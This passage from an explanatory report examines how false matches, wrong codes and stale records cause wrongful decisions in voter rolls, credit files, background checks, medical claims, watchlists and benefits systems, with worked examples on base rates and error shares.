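1 − (1 − 1/18,262)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 5%

The number of pairs who share a birth date grows with the square of the number of people who share a name. Among 10,000 people with the same name, about 2,700 pairs share a birth date, and each person has a 42% chance of sharing theirs with at least one of the others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, cited an estimate in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that more than 25,000 people in the United States are named Maria Garcia. If their births were spread over 50 years, about three-quarters of them would share a birth date with another Maria Garcia.

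Real births are less even than this, which makes collisions more frequent. Goel and colleagues found that voters named June were often born in June, and voters named Josefina on 19 March, the name's feast day. First names also go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age. To allow for this, the researchers counted the voters with each combination of first name, surname and birth year. If there are n of them, and a share p_b was born on day b of the year, then the expected number of pairs that share a birth date by chance is

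n(n − 1)/2 × Σ p_b²

The sum is smallest when births are even, so any clustering raises the expected number of chance pairs.

In about 104 million records of votes cast in 2012, the researchers found 763,133 pairs with the same first name, surname and date of birth. After subtracting the pairs expected by chance, they estimated that about 22,000 people had voted twice. An older method that ignored changing fashions in names gave an estimate of about 200,000 from the same records. Even 22,000 may be too high, because poll workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. If they did so for 1.3% of registrations, those errors alone could explain nearly all of the remaining pairs.

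### The Interstate Crosscheck programme

American states have used names and birth dates to look for duplicate voter registrations. States in the Interstate Crosscheck Program pooled their voter rolls, and the program sent each state a list of its registrations that had the same first name, surname and date of birth as a registration in another member state. In 2012 it compared more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

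Goel and colleagues obtained the 2012 list of 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. Iowa also told them whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Two strangers have the same four digits only once in 10,000 cases, so the digits are a good test of whether both records belong to the same person. Both states had the digits for 34,900 pairs.

| Iowa pairs in 2012 with known digits | Same digits | Different digits | Share with different digits |
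|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 | 26% |
| Pairs in which both registrations voted | 7 | 1,476 | 99.5% |

About a quarter of the 2012 pairs with digits from both states were false matches, and in 2014 the share was 30%. The true figures may be a little lower, since a typing error in the digits makes one person look like two. The other 65% of the 2012 pairs lacked the digits in at least one state and could have had a different error rate. An official looking up one of those pairs would have had no easy way to tell whether the records belonged to one person or two.

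The second row of the table shows that the same matching rule can be fairly reliable for one purpose and nearly useless for another. Many people move to another state without cancelling their old registration, so most matches on the whole list are one person registered twice. But hardly anybody votes twice, so when officials look only at pairs in which votes were cast under both registrations, they exclude nearly all of these real duplicates and are left with namesakes who each voted once.

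Goel and colleagues are best known for estimating that cancelling the older registration in each pair would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. The estimate comes from the 25,987 pairs that probably did belong to the same person, so it doesn't measure false matches, although people sometimes cite it that way. In 2,542 of these pairs, the voter had used only the registration with the earlier date, so the rule would have cancelled the one she used even though the match was correct. This can happen when somebody moves back to a state that kept the original date on her registration. Indiana told its local officials to cancel the Indiana registration whenever it was the older of the two.

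### Mixed credit files

Credit bureaus have full nine-digit Social Security numbers, which most voter rolls lack, but they still produce mixed files, which combine two people's credit histories. In her testimony to Congress, *Consumer Credit Reporting*, Wu (2021) blamed loose matching criteria, especially accepting a match on only seven of the nine digits. Chi Chi Wu is a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for low-income consumers.

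Tolerating a wrong digit or two lets a system find people whose numbers were mistyped. If clerks mistype 1% of digits, about 9% of the nine-digit numbers they enter will contain an error. A system that requires all nine digits to match will miss those people, while one that accepts any seven will miss fewer than one in 10,000.

But the seven-digit test also accepts many more strangers. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, 2,998 match Joan's in at least seven positions: her own, 81 that differ in one digit and 2,916 that differ in two. Wu put the number of Americans in the credit reporting system at 208 million. If their Social Security numbers were random, about 620 other people would pass the test for any one person. In Fellegi–Sunter terms, partial agreement is worth about 11.5 points less than full agreement. The name and other fields have to make up the difference, but they distinguish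 people poorly when the name is common or the other person is a relative.

Until 2011 the Social Security Administration issued Social Security numbers by region and in sequence, so twins whose parents applied for both at once could get numbers that differed only at the end. Wu cites the journalist Mitchell Clark, whose file the credit bureaus kept mixing with his twin sister Alita's. Her name sometimes appeared with his number, and sometimes both names appeared under one number. Lenders turned both twins down for credit cards although each had good credit, and a bank that Clark had used for years refused him a car loan.

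A bureau can also receive a debt that already has the wrong person's name on it. One debt collector reported 19 medical bills of an 83-year-old man, Francisco Perez Gonzalez, as debts of his son, Francisco J. Perez Ramones. The son disputed them about 30 times and pointed out that the two men had different names and birth dates. The bureaus accepted the collector's answer each time. Stricter matching at the bureaus would not have helped him, because the collector made the false match before sending them the data.

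The number of mixed files is unclear. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that one in five consumers in its study had an error on at least one of their three credit reports, but that figure covers errors of every kind. The three large bureaus agreed to tighten their matching in a 2015 settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general. Wu told Congress in 2021 that mixed files were still causing problems.

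### Criminal background checks

Employers and landlords often buy criminal records from screening companies, which search bulk copies of court and prison data. The best direct test of these reports is *The Problem with Criminal Records*, by the criminologists Lageson and Stewart (2024). They compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private checks on each person, one from a service that federal credit-reporting law regulates and one from a service it does not. They also interviewed participants.

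On the regulated checks, 60% of participants had at least one false positive, an entry that the official record did not support, compared with 50% on the unregulated checks. Nearly all participants also had at least one false negative, meaning the private check left out something in the official record. In a statement that HR Dive quoted, Stewart said part of the cause was matching by name and birth date instead of by fingerprints.

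These percentages don't measure only false matches, because a private check can also be wrong when the company's copy of the court data is out of date or incomplete. The study also examined the criminal histories of just 101 people from one state, so it can't give an error rate for all job applicants, most of whom have no convictions. It does establish that the same reports can contain many wrong entries and also omit many correct ones, so the companies had not accepted a few false matches in exchange for a complete record.

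*Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson* (Nelson, 2022) cites figures on false matches from a court case against First Advantage, a large screening firm. The firm prepared 3.5 million reports between 2010 and 2013, and people disputed 17,431 of them. It revised 14,346 reports, and in 13,346 of those cases (93%) the person had complained that a record belonged to somebody else.

Richard Williams, who brought that case, lost two jobs because the firm attributed another person's criminal records to him. He had the report corrected both times, but by then the employers had hired someone else.

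### TransUnion and the sanctions list

The weakest form of matching uses the name alone. TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, used it to warn lenders that an applicant might be on the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of people American businesses may not deal with. Very few people on that list apply for American car loans, but many other applicants have similar names, so nearly every alert would be false even if the software compared the names perfectly.

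In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this method did not meet the legal standard of accuracy. Information in TransUnion's own files showed that the alert about Cortez referred to someone else. According to the CFPB, the company did not adequately change its practice, and a second customer, Sergio Ramirez, sued over similar alerts. A jury found against TransUnion, and another appeals court upheld the verdict in 2020. The court held that the company had broken the law wilfully because *Cortez* had made the requirement clear.

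The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) on the question of who could sue, without finding that the matching was adequate. Ramirez represented 8,185 people with alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question. The Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the alerts and could not claim damages for them. The ruling makes it harder to challenge false matches before anyone has acted on them, even though the same software produced all 8,185 alerts.

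### The 2021 opinion on name-only matching

Five months after that ruling, the CFPB published its opinion on name-only matching. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell reports on people to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The CFPB said that a company breaks this rule if it matches records by first name and surname alone. If a source gives only names, the company has to consult another source before it includes the record. In an accompanying press release, the CFPB warned that matching by name and date of birth could also lead to mistaken identity, which is consistent with the calculation for Maria Garcia.

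The CFPB was also concerned about who is affected by these errors. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Surnames were similarly concentrated among Black and Asian Americans. On average, each of the 26 surnames belonged to about one Hispanic person in 104, and each of the 319 to about one white person in 1,276. Two different Hispanic people are therefore about twelve times more likely to match by chance on one of their group's common surnames than two different white people are on one of theirs. A Fellegi–Sunter system should give the Hispanic match 3.6 fewer points. A system that gives every surname the same weight doesn't make this adjustment, and name-only matching has no other field to reduce the resulting errors.

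The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The NCLC, which still lists the opinion as withdrawn, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that nothing in the notice disputed the content of any of the documents.

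Name-only matching is still legally risky because the statute has not changed and *Cortez* remains a precedent. But a company that uses it has less reason to expect a federal investigation. The law firm Goodwin reported in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) that the CFPB largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025, when it received a record number of complaints on the subject.

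### The case for looser matching

The low error rates that screening firms often cite in their defense can understate the problem. About 0.4% of First Advantage's reports led to a correction for mistaken identity, but Nelson, of the NCLC, says many people never see the report that lost them a job, or don't know that they can dispute it. The rate is also calculated over all reports, including those that found no record and so can't contain somebody else's conviction. If one report in ten listed a criminal record, the confirmed errors would make up nearly 4% of those.

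A better defence is that stricter matching misses true records. The threshold table shows why this is unavoidable when the software has only the same few fields to compare. An employer hiring a driver may reasonably care more about missing a drink-driving conviction than about a false match that the applicant can correct.

From July 2017, under a plan that grew out of the 2015 settlement, the credit bureaus accepted a public record only if it included a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth. They removed records that did not meet this standard, and by April 2018 they had stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens altogether. Many of those judgments and liens must have been real debts of the people listed, but lenders who relied on the bureaus could no longer see them.

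A firm can reduce both wrong matches and missed matches by obtaining another identifying detail, such as a birth date. First Advantage reported one man as a sex offender when the record belonged to his biological father. The company had bought bulk data with few personal details. A federal court noted that Pennsylvania's own files had the birth dates needed to tell the two men apart, although the company still won the case. Checking those files would have cleared the son without hiding the father's record from anyone who ran a check on the father.

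An extra check takes the company time and money, while a false match mostly harms the applicant. Sex-offender entries are rare enough that a company could look up every one by hand. Over five years, people disputed 3,726 of First Advantage's sex-offender entries, and the company removed 3,594 (96%). It could have made many of the same comparisons before sending the reports.

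## How does a wrong code change a decision?

A record can be current and in the right person's file but still be false because a clerk or a program recorded a fact under the wrong code. Joan Pereira, a permanent teacher, lost 25 points at her bank when a clerk entered her job as "casual". Most of the evidence on these errors comes from medicine, where codes determine payment and hospitals audit them.

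### Why systems use codes

Codes give decision software the fixed values it needs, and they are also used to count cases and pay for them. Scandinavian hospitals summarise each patient's visit in codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) and receive part of their funding based on those codes, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. Officials also use the codes to measure the volume and quality of care. Junior doctors commonly do the coding in Scandinavia, whereas Britain and the United States train specialist coders.

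Reducing a dispute to a code loses detail. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, describes how the company handles some 765,000 disputes a month. A customer may write a full page about a false debt, but Equifax generally sends the firm that reported the debt a form with one or two numeric codes, any documents the customer supplied and sometimes a line of text. Customers who complain online pick from a menu that covers less than a quarter of the codes. Equifax has no code for a debt that reappears after it was deleted in an earlier dispute, so it handles the new complaint as if the deletion had never happened. The company settled without admitting or denying these findings.

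A code can also add detail that nobody recorded. ICD-10-CM, the American version of the disease classification, is a tree, and only the codes at the ends of its branches are valid for billing, as *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) explains. If a doctor writes just "type 2 diabetes", the matching code, E11, is too general to bill. The coder normally enters E11.9, "type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications", which adds a statement about complications that the doctor never made.

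### Four routes to a wrong code

Sometimes the person entering the data knows the right value but makes a slip, such as mistyping a digit or clicking the next line in a menu. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) gives the example of an insurer denying a claim because a misspelled name prevents it from identifying the patient.

A coder can also misread the source document. A doctor who orders a test to "rule out diabetes" only suspects the disease, and American coding rules for outpatients forbid recording a suspected disease as a confirmed one. A coder who overlooks the words "rule out" will record that the patient has diabetes.

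In other cases no available category fits, so more careful typing would not help. Examples include the amputee whom an assessor recorded as having no foot problems and the reappearing debt at Equifax.

Finally, a program may convert values wrongly when it moves them between systems. Suppose a clinic's old software stores prediabetes as 2, and its new software uses 2 for type 2 diabetes. If the import program copies the numbers without translating them, the new software will list every patient with prediabetes as having type 2 diabetes. The false house prices in Cook County probably arose in a similar way, from a wrong tax rate in a formula. Unlike a slip or a misreading, which usually affects one record, a faulty conversion affects every record with the same value.

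### One medical claim

Daniel Reyes, an invented American patient, has an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of 6.1%. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above and prediabetes from 5.7% to 6.4%. Daniel's doctor writes "Prediabetes. Refer to diabetes prevention programme" after seeing his blood test. The programme is a year of group classes on diet and exercise, which his health plan pays for if a member has prediabetes but not diabetes.

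The clinic's coder turns the note into two codes. The procedure code, 0403T, identifies a session of the programme. The diagnosis code gives the reason for the session and should be R73.03, prediabetes. The coder reads the note too quickly and enters E11.9 instead.

The claim goes to the insurer without the doctor's note. The insurer's software looks up the procedure in a table of acceptable diagnoses:

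| Diagnosis code sent with 0403T | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R73.03 | Prediabetes | Pay |
| E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | Deny |
| R73.3 | No such code | Return to the clinic as invalid |

Daniel receives a denial with the standard reason that the diagnosis is inconsistent with the procedure. The software applied the plan's policy correctly, but the diagnosis code was wrong. If the clinic replaces E11.9 with R73.03 and resubmits the claim, the insurer pays, so the miscoding caused the denial.

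The last row of the table shows that some mistakes that look worse do less damage. A code that doesn't exist stops the claim, and the clinic learns what to fix. E11.9 is a valid code for a common disease, so the insurer's check shows only that the diagnosis and the procedure conflict. It doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether both are right and the plan doesn't cover the service.

### How many denials come from coding?

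The best American figures on denials come from insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, who must report them to the government. In 2024 they denied 85 million of 451 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19%. KFF calculated that 25% of the reasons they gave were administrative, a category that includes missing information but also duplicate claims, late claims and unapproved providers. Another 36% fell under "other", 13% concerned excluded services, 9% a missing authorisation or referral and 5% medical necessity.

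These data have no separate category for coding errors, so they cannot show how many denials begin with a wrong code. An insurer could count Daniel's denial as administrative, as an excluded service or as "other". The 19% also excludes claims that an insurer first denies and then pays on resubmission, so it leaves out some of the errors that clinics fix.

The administrative share of denials was 18% in 2023, according to KFF. The increase in that share may reflect a change in labelling rather than more errors, since insurers differ greatly in how they use the categories. One Arizona insurer attributed 97% of its denials to a missing authorisation or referral.

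The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, checks a random sample of claims each year against its coverage, coding and payment rules. In the 2025 fiscal year it estimated that 6.55% of payments in traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, were improper. MedPAC (2026), a body that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that most of these errors came from insufficient documentation. Becker's, in *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*, quotes CMS's explanation that the total includes underpayments and payments that reviewers had too little information to judge. The 6.55% therefore doesn't show how often codes are wrong or claims are wrongly denied.

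### The code stays in the patient's history

Even if the clinic corrects Daniel's claim and he attends his classes, the false diagnosis may remain in the insurer's database of past claims and the clinic's list of his conditions. Software that calculates risk scores often searches such histories for any sign of a disease, so even when few visits are miscoded, a large share of the diagnoses it finds can be false.

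Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have diabetes. A program counts everyone with at least one diabetes code in the past five years as diabetic, and it finds all 100. The other 900 make 20 visits each, and one visit in 500 produces a false diabetes code. The chance that a given patient without diabetes gets at least one such code is

1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

About 35 people without diabetes therefore join the 100 who have it, and they make up 26% of the program's list.

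If errors were independent, a program that required codes from two separate visits would wrongly include fewer than one person on average. But a clinic's software may copy an old diagnosis into each new claim, so that one misreading produces several matching codes that look like repeated confirmation.

Researchers who reuse billing codes can select the wrong patients. *TriNetX and Real-World Evidence*, a review of research with electronic health records, cites a study that used ICD codes to find people with lung cancer. Only 65% of the people it identified had the disease.

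False diagnoses also affect payments. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients, and pays more for patients whose diagnoses predict higher costs. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)* estimated that 6.09% of these payments in 2023 were improper. The gross error was about $23.67 billion and the net error about $19.20 billion. If the net figure is overpayments minus underpayments, the government overpaid by about $21.4 billion and underpaid by about $2.2 billion.

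Becker's reported that most of these errors involved diagnoses that the insurers' documentation did not adequately support. An unsupported diagnosis may still be true, and some false ones are not innocent mistakes, since insurers earn more by adding diagnoses. Once a false code is in the record, the reason for it makes little difference to the patient.

### Audits of coding accuracy

A 2012 systematic review by Burns and colleagues gathered British studies of hospital coding, most of which compared the codes with patients' notes. The median accuracy was 83.2%, and individual studies ranged from 50.5% to 97.8%.

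More recent audits fall in the same range. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* found that 340 of 445 principal diagnoses (76.4%) at a Malaysian teaching hospital had the right code. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from the 78.7% that another team found at a hospital in Lagos. The codes were right more often when the discharge summary was complete, which suggests that some of the errors come from what doctors write down.

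Studies that check several codes per patient tend to find more errors. If each code has a 76.4% chance of being right and errors are independent, a record with three codes will have all of them right only 45% of the time. This may partly explain why an earlier Malaysian study reported an error rate of 49.8%.

An error count that includes only incorrect codes can also miss codes that are too imprecise for the decision. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* covers four public emergency departments in Tasmania, where clinicians assign the codes themselves. Reviewers judged 66.8% of the codes accurate and 4.3% incorrect. The rest were presumably too broad or imprecise for either label. For example, "abdominal pain" is true of a patient with appendicitis, but an insurer may not accept that code as a reason for surgery.

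The reviewers agreed with each other on accuracy in 69.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit result of 67% accuracy therefore partly reflects the auditors' judgement.

A Korean hospital used software to check new records against coding rules each day. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* reports that the software checked 17,138 items and flagged 576, of which the hospital's own coders confirmed 50 as errors. Among diagnoses that insurers often reject, it flagged 360 and the coders confirmed 13. The coders therefore judged most of the flagged codes to be correct. The study can't give a total error rate because it reports no check of the items that the software passed.

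### Language models as coders

Language models can read the doctor's note directly, and their accuracy depends heavily on how much of the task they have to do. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a search engine first proposed codes from a classification for primary care, and the model only had to choose one. Many models scored above 0.8 on F1, the 0-to-1 measure that Budach and colleagues used. Models with fewer than three billion parameters had trouble following the required format and sometimes invented codes. Some of DeepSeek-R1's apparent mistakes pointed to inconsistencies in the researchers' answer key.

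Coding a whole note is harder than coding a single term. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested several openly available models, including Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, and found that diagnosis codes were the most error-prone part of the output. Some models gave incomplete or made-up codes, and some kept inventing diagnoses even after the researchers added a system that looked up reference material. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites near-perfect accuracy for models with lookup tools, but only on tasks that involved coding a single term.

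Invented codes are less dangerous than valid but incorrect ones, because an insurer's software rejects a code that isn't on the list. An incorrect code from a nearby branch of the code hierarchy passes that check, as Daniel's E11.9 did. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* addressed these errors by adding a second step, in which the model compared related codes with the note before choosing one. This step raised the F1 score of Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by up to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

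These results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, since all four papers came out before the strongest current models and some tested very small models. The figures also can't be compared directly with the human audits, because the papers report F1 scores on prepared notes, while the audits report the share of real patients with a correct diagnosis code.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list

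Outside medicine, a single wrong entry led to an arrest. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford in November 2004 when Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent, filled in a form to put her on several government watchlists. After a five-day trial, Alsup (2014) set out the facts in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. Kelley meant to put her on the list for extra airport screening, the list that visa officers consult, and the lists that go to Canada and Australia, but not on the no-fly list.

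The form asked agents to tick the lists a person should not be on, but Kelley ticked the four he wanted Ibrahim on. His form therefore kept her off those four and put her on the no-fly list and a border-inspection database. An agent who left every box blank would have put her on every list. One of her expert witnesses called the form's design odd in a Just Security commentary.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials took her off the no-fly list around that time, and she flew the next day.

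Kelley misread the form, not the evidence about Ibrahim. If he had filled it in as he intended, she would have faced extra screening but could have boarded her flight, so the miscoding explains the arrest. It doesn't clearly explain her later visa trouble. The State Department revoked her student visa that same month. One of its officials wrote of a stack of cases, including hers, that there was no practical way to find out why each person was under investigation. The department would treat the investigation itself as a sign that the person might be ineligible. Kelley had meant to put Ibrahim on the visa list anyway, and the refusals in 2009 and 2013 rested on separate classified information.

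The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat and should never have been on the no-fly list. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. Alsup ordered the agencies to search all their databases and delete or correct every entry that came from the form. The central watchlist sends copies to other agencies, but corrections to it did not automatically reach them.

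### The Equifax scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out certain facts about people's borrowing, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. If the fixed date were a year old, for example, a late payment from 25 months ago would look 13 months old, and a model that penalised late payments in the past two years would lower the score. According to the CFPB, Equifax had put test code into a live system, and the fault lasted until 8 April.

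Equifax found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Far fewer probably got a different decision. If scores were spread evenly from 300 to 850, a 10-point fall would push about one applicant in 55 below any given threshold, or about 11,000 of the 600,000 if each had applied for one loan. The CFPB wrote that "thousands" may have received worse terms. The 11,000 figure is only a rough check, because real scores are not evenly spread and lenders often use several thresholds to set interest rates.

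Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) reports that the coding error allegedly lowered the scores of 76,000 New Yorkers. The settlement came to less than $10 per person. In National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, an Equifax spokesperson said that the information in people's credit reports had not changed. Someone who was denied a loan and ordered her report would therefore have found nothing to dispute. But lenders received false scores, so the mistakes they made as a result count as data errors.

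In principle, a fault like this is easier to find than Kelley's. Average scores shift when hundreds of thousands of people lose points at once, and a company that keeps its old inputs can recalculate every score. Overall statistics would not have revealed that one student was wrongly on a no-fly list.

The repair is harder when the faulty program also changes stored records. In the same month, another fault at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The company fixed the program on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November. While doing so, it found another 10,000, some of which may have dated back to January 2020.

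## Why do high-volume systems let the errors through?

Suppose a benefits agency runs 10 million people's records through a program that flags those who look ineligible. Only 0.1% of the people, or 10,000, are ineligible, and the program flags 90% of them. Because of stale records, false matches and wrong codes, it also flags 0.2% of the 9,990,000 who are eligible. The agency ends up with 9,000 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones, so 69% of the people it flags are eligible.

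The agency could truthfully announce that 99.8% of eligible people passed the check, but an official who has to act on a flag needs the 69% figure. The two percentages have different denominators, as did the competing figures for SAVE.

### What moves the result

Let p be the share of people who are ineligible, c the share of those people whom the program catches, and f the share of eligible people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is

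W = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

The table changes one rate at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 19,980 | 69% |
| The program catches every ineligible person | 10,000 | 19,980 | 67% |
| The program catches only half of them | 5,000 | 19,980 | 80% |
| The false-flag rate falls to 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 53% |
| The false-flag rate falls to 0.02% | 9,000 | 1,998 | 18% |
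| 1% of people are ineligible | 90,000 | 19,800 | 18% |
| 0.01% of people are ineligible | 900 | 19,998 | 96% |

A better detector hardly helps, because the share of flags that are wrong depends mostly on how the false-flag rate compares with the share of people who are ineligible. When few people are ineligible, the data must be very clean. Repeating the check makes things worse if the false records aren't corrected. If the agency removes the 9,000 ineligible people it caught but leaves those records alone, next year's run will find at most 900 of the remaining 1,000 and flag the same 19,980 eligible people again, so 96% of the flags will be wrong.

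The share of flags that are wrong does not depend on the number of records. An office with 10,000 records would get about 9 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, and a clerk could phone all 29 people in a couple of days. The large agency has 28,980 flags, and checking them at half an hour each would take nine people a full year, so it has a strong reason to send a standard letter instead.

Real programmes often look for more common problems and do better than the example, though not always by much. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21% of the British government's targeted reviews of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, uncovered a payment error. In the Netherlands, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted that half of the address investigations that followed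 an automatic warning had led to a correction. They also asked whether municipalities had investigated every warning or only some. If officials picked the most promising ones, fewer than half of all warnings may have been right. Neither figure measures data errors alone, since true but unusual facts can also trigger a review.

### Software has only its own fields

Families of dead veterans can receive compensation from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) if a condition linked to military service caused the death, and the VA used rule-based software to decide these claims. In one case, the VA had already accepted that a veteran's hypertension was linked to his service. His death certificate listed the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different disease, but the software approved his family's claim on the ground that hypertension had killed him. A doctor would have noticed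 the difference immediately, but the software contained no medical knowledge.

WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) describes a system that repeated a rule error in about 8,000 of 8,100 decisions. Its letters left out findings or summaries of evidence that the law requires. The 98% in the headline mostly reflects these omissions, not wrong payments. The auditors estimated overpayments of at least $2.7 million. One family wrongly received over $22,000, and if that was typical, about 120 families were overpaid.

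Staff in a high-volume office may have no more information than the software. Arjan Widlak runs the Kafkabrigade, a Dutch foundation that investigates bureaucratic failures. In *Deep dive in de digitale kooi* (2018), he writes that data make organisations blind. Facts arrive through online forms or from other agencies, and decisions go out without anyone handling them. Employees can no longer spot an unusual case, so the person affected has to point it out.

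### Tests compare the software with its specification

Before a program goes live, testers check that it does what its specification requires. If the rule is to flag every noncitizen, they enter "noncitizen" and look for a flag. The program can pass this test even if the real database contains errors.

Automatic checks on the records themselves can also miss false information. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested four such checks on records of how people had reached a decision. The researchers damaged three records in 164 ways, for instance by deleting a field or making two fields contradict each other, and the checks rejected all 164. They then changed 15 values in one record to make a split vote look unanimous, and the record passed every check. Finding the falsehood would have required an independent source, in this case the voting platform's log.

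The Dutch government has checked its civil registry against another database and against reality. NL Digital Government, an official website, reports that 99.9% of people in the registry had a correct link to the national register of addresses and buildings in 2025. An earlier report on the same site estimated that 97.4% of registered addresses corresponded to reality. The flat Joan left last year is still a real address with a valid link, so her outdated record counts as correct in the first measurement and as an error in the second.

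In a country of about 18 million people, 2.6% is roughly 470,000 wrong addresses. If one in 13 of them caused a wrong flag, the false-flag rate would be 0.2%, as in the example.

### Data collected for another purpose

Agencies save money by reusing data, but they risk misreading it, as the lender did when it took a delivery address for Joan's home. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, gives the example of income. One organisation counts only monthly salary, while another adds benefits and allowances. If they share a single field called "income", one of them will calculate with the wrong amount.

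A register that serves every agency has to choose one definition of an address, although different laws may use the word differently. Widlak calls this the illusion of a shared concept. Travel records caused similar trouble in Britain, where the tax authority suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

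Reusing data can also make a trivial mistake serious. Effortmark's *How to think about errors in services* uses the term "delayed impact" for errors that do no harm until somebody needs the data for something else. A postman can work out a misspelt street name, but a matching program may treat it as a different address.

Making data easier to reuse also encourages more reuse, and each additional use gives an old error another chance to affect a decision. The Dutch advisory board on regulatory burden (ATR) reported in *Vermindering van regeldruk door de BRP* (2019) that when applying for a certificate of good conduct became easier, organisations began to require one in more situations.

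### Silence counts as confirmation

An agency with thousands of flags commonly writes to everyone flagged and treats silence as confirming the flag. Texas did this with flagged voters, and American states did something similar with Medicaid renewals. The inference works only if the letter arrives, the person understands it, she answers in time and the agency processes her answer. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an eligible person gets through all four only 66% of the time.

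In the example, the letters would clear about 13,100 of the 19,980 eligible people who were flagged, and the other 6,900 would lose their payments. Even if every ineligible person failed to respond, 43% of the people who lost their payments would be eligible.

In New Zealand, a new law required people on certain benefits to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development had expected most of them to do this online, but so many used paper that staff fell behind, and the ministry suspended the benefits of some people who had already replied. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*, the prime minister had told parliament that processing delays had not led to wrongful cancellations. The ministry later apologised and paid people back. It could not say how many people were affected because the information was in individual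 files.

Agencies can also mistake a lack of complaints for accuracy. People who receive too much have little reason to complain, and people who receive too little may not know what they are owed.

### The person affected pays for the error

Suppose that checking a flag costs the agency €15 and that a wrongly stopped payment costs an eligible person €300 in money and time. Checking all 28,980 flags would cost about €435,000 and save eligible people about €6 million. The checks are worthwhile, but only their cost appears in the agency's budget. If the agency also counts every stopped payment as a saving, wrongly stopped payments make its results look better.

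The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, criticised it in 2011 for assuming its data were reliable, ignoring the margin of error and shifting the resulting problems to citizens, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2*.

People may have to sue to find out what data an agency holds about them. VATupdate's *Court ruling on access to personal data from Tax and Customs Administration* (2025) describes a case in The Hague about a citizen's request for his data from the Dutch tax authority, which had about 970 systems that might contain it. The court held that a general overview of those systems did not prove that searching them all would be disproportionately burdensome, and ordered a new decision specifying which systems the authority had searched.

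### One address, many agencies

All Dutch public bodies use the civil registry, the Basisregistratie Personen (BRP), according to *Adres in beeld* (2026) from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG). Municipalities maintain the entries. Anyone who lives lawfully in the country for more than four months must register a home address or, if they have none, a postal address. Agencies that need an address take it from the registry.

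Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, studied how this arrangement affects people who don't fit it. *Including the most excluded*, a later paper on homelessness, summarises their finding that the registry had become a tool for including and excluding people as well as a source of information. Nouws et al. (2022) define a digital cage as rigid algorithms and information systems that result in "automation creating its own reality".

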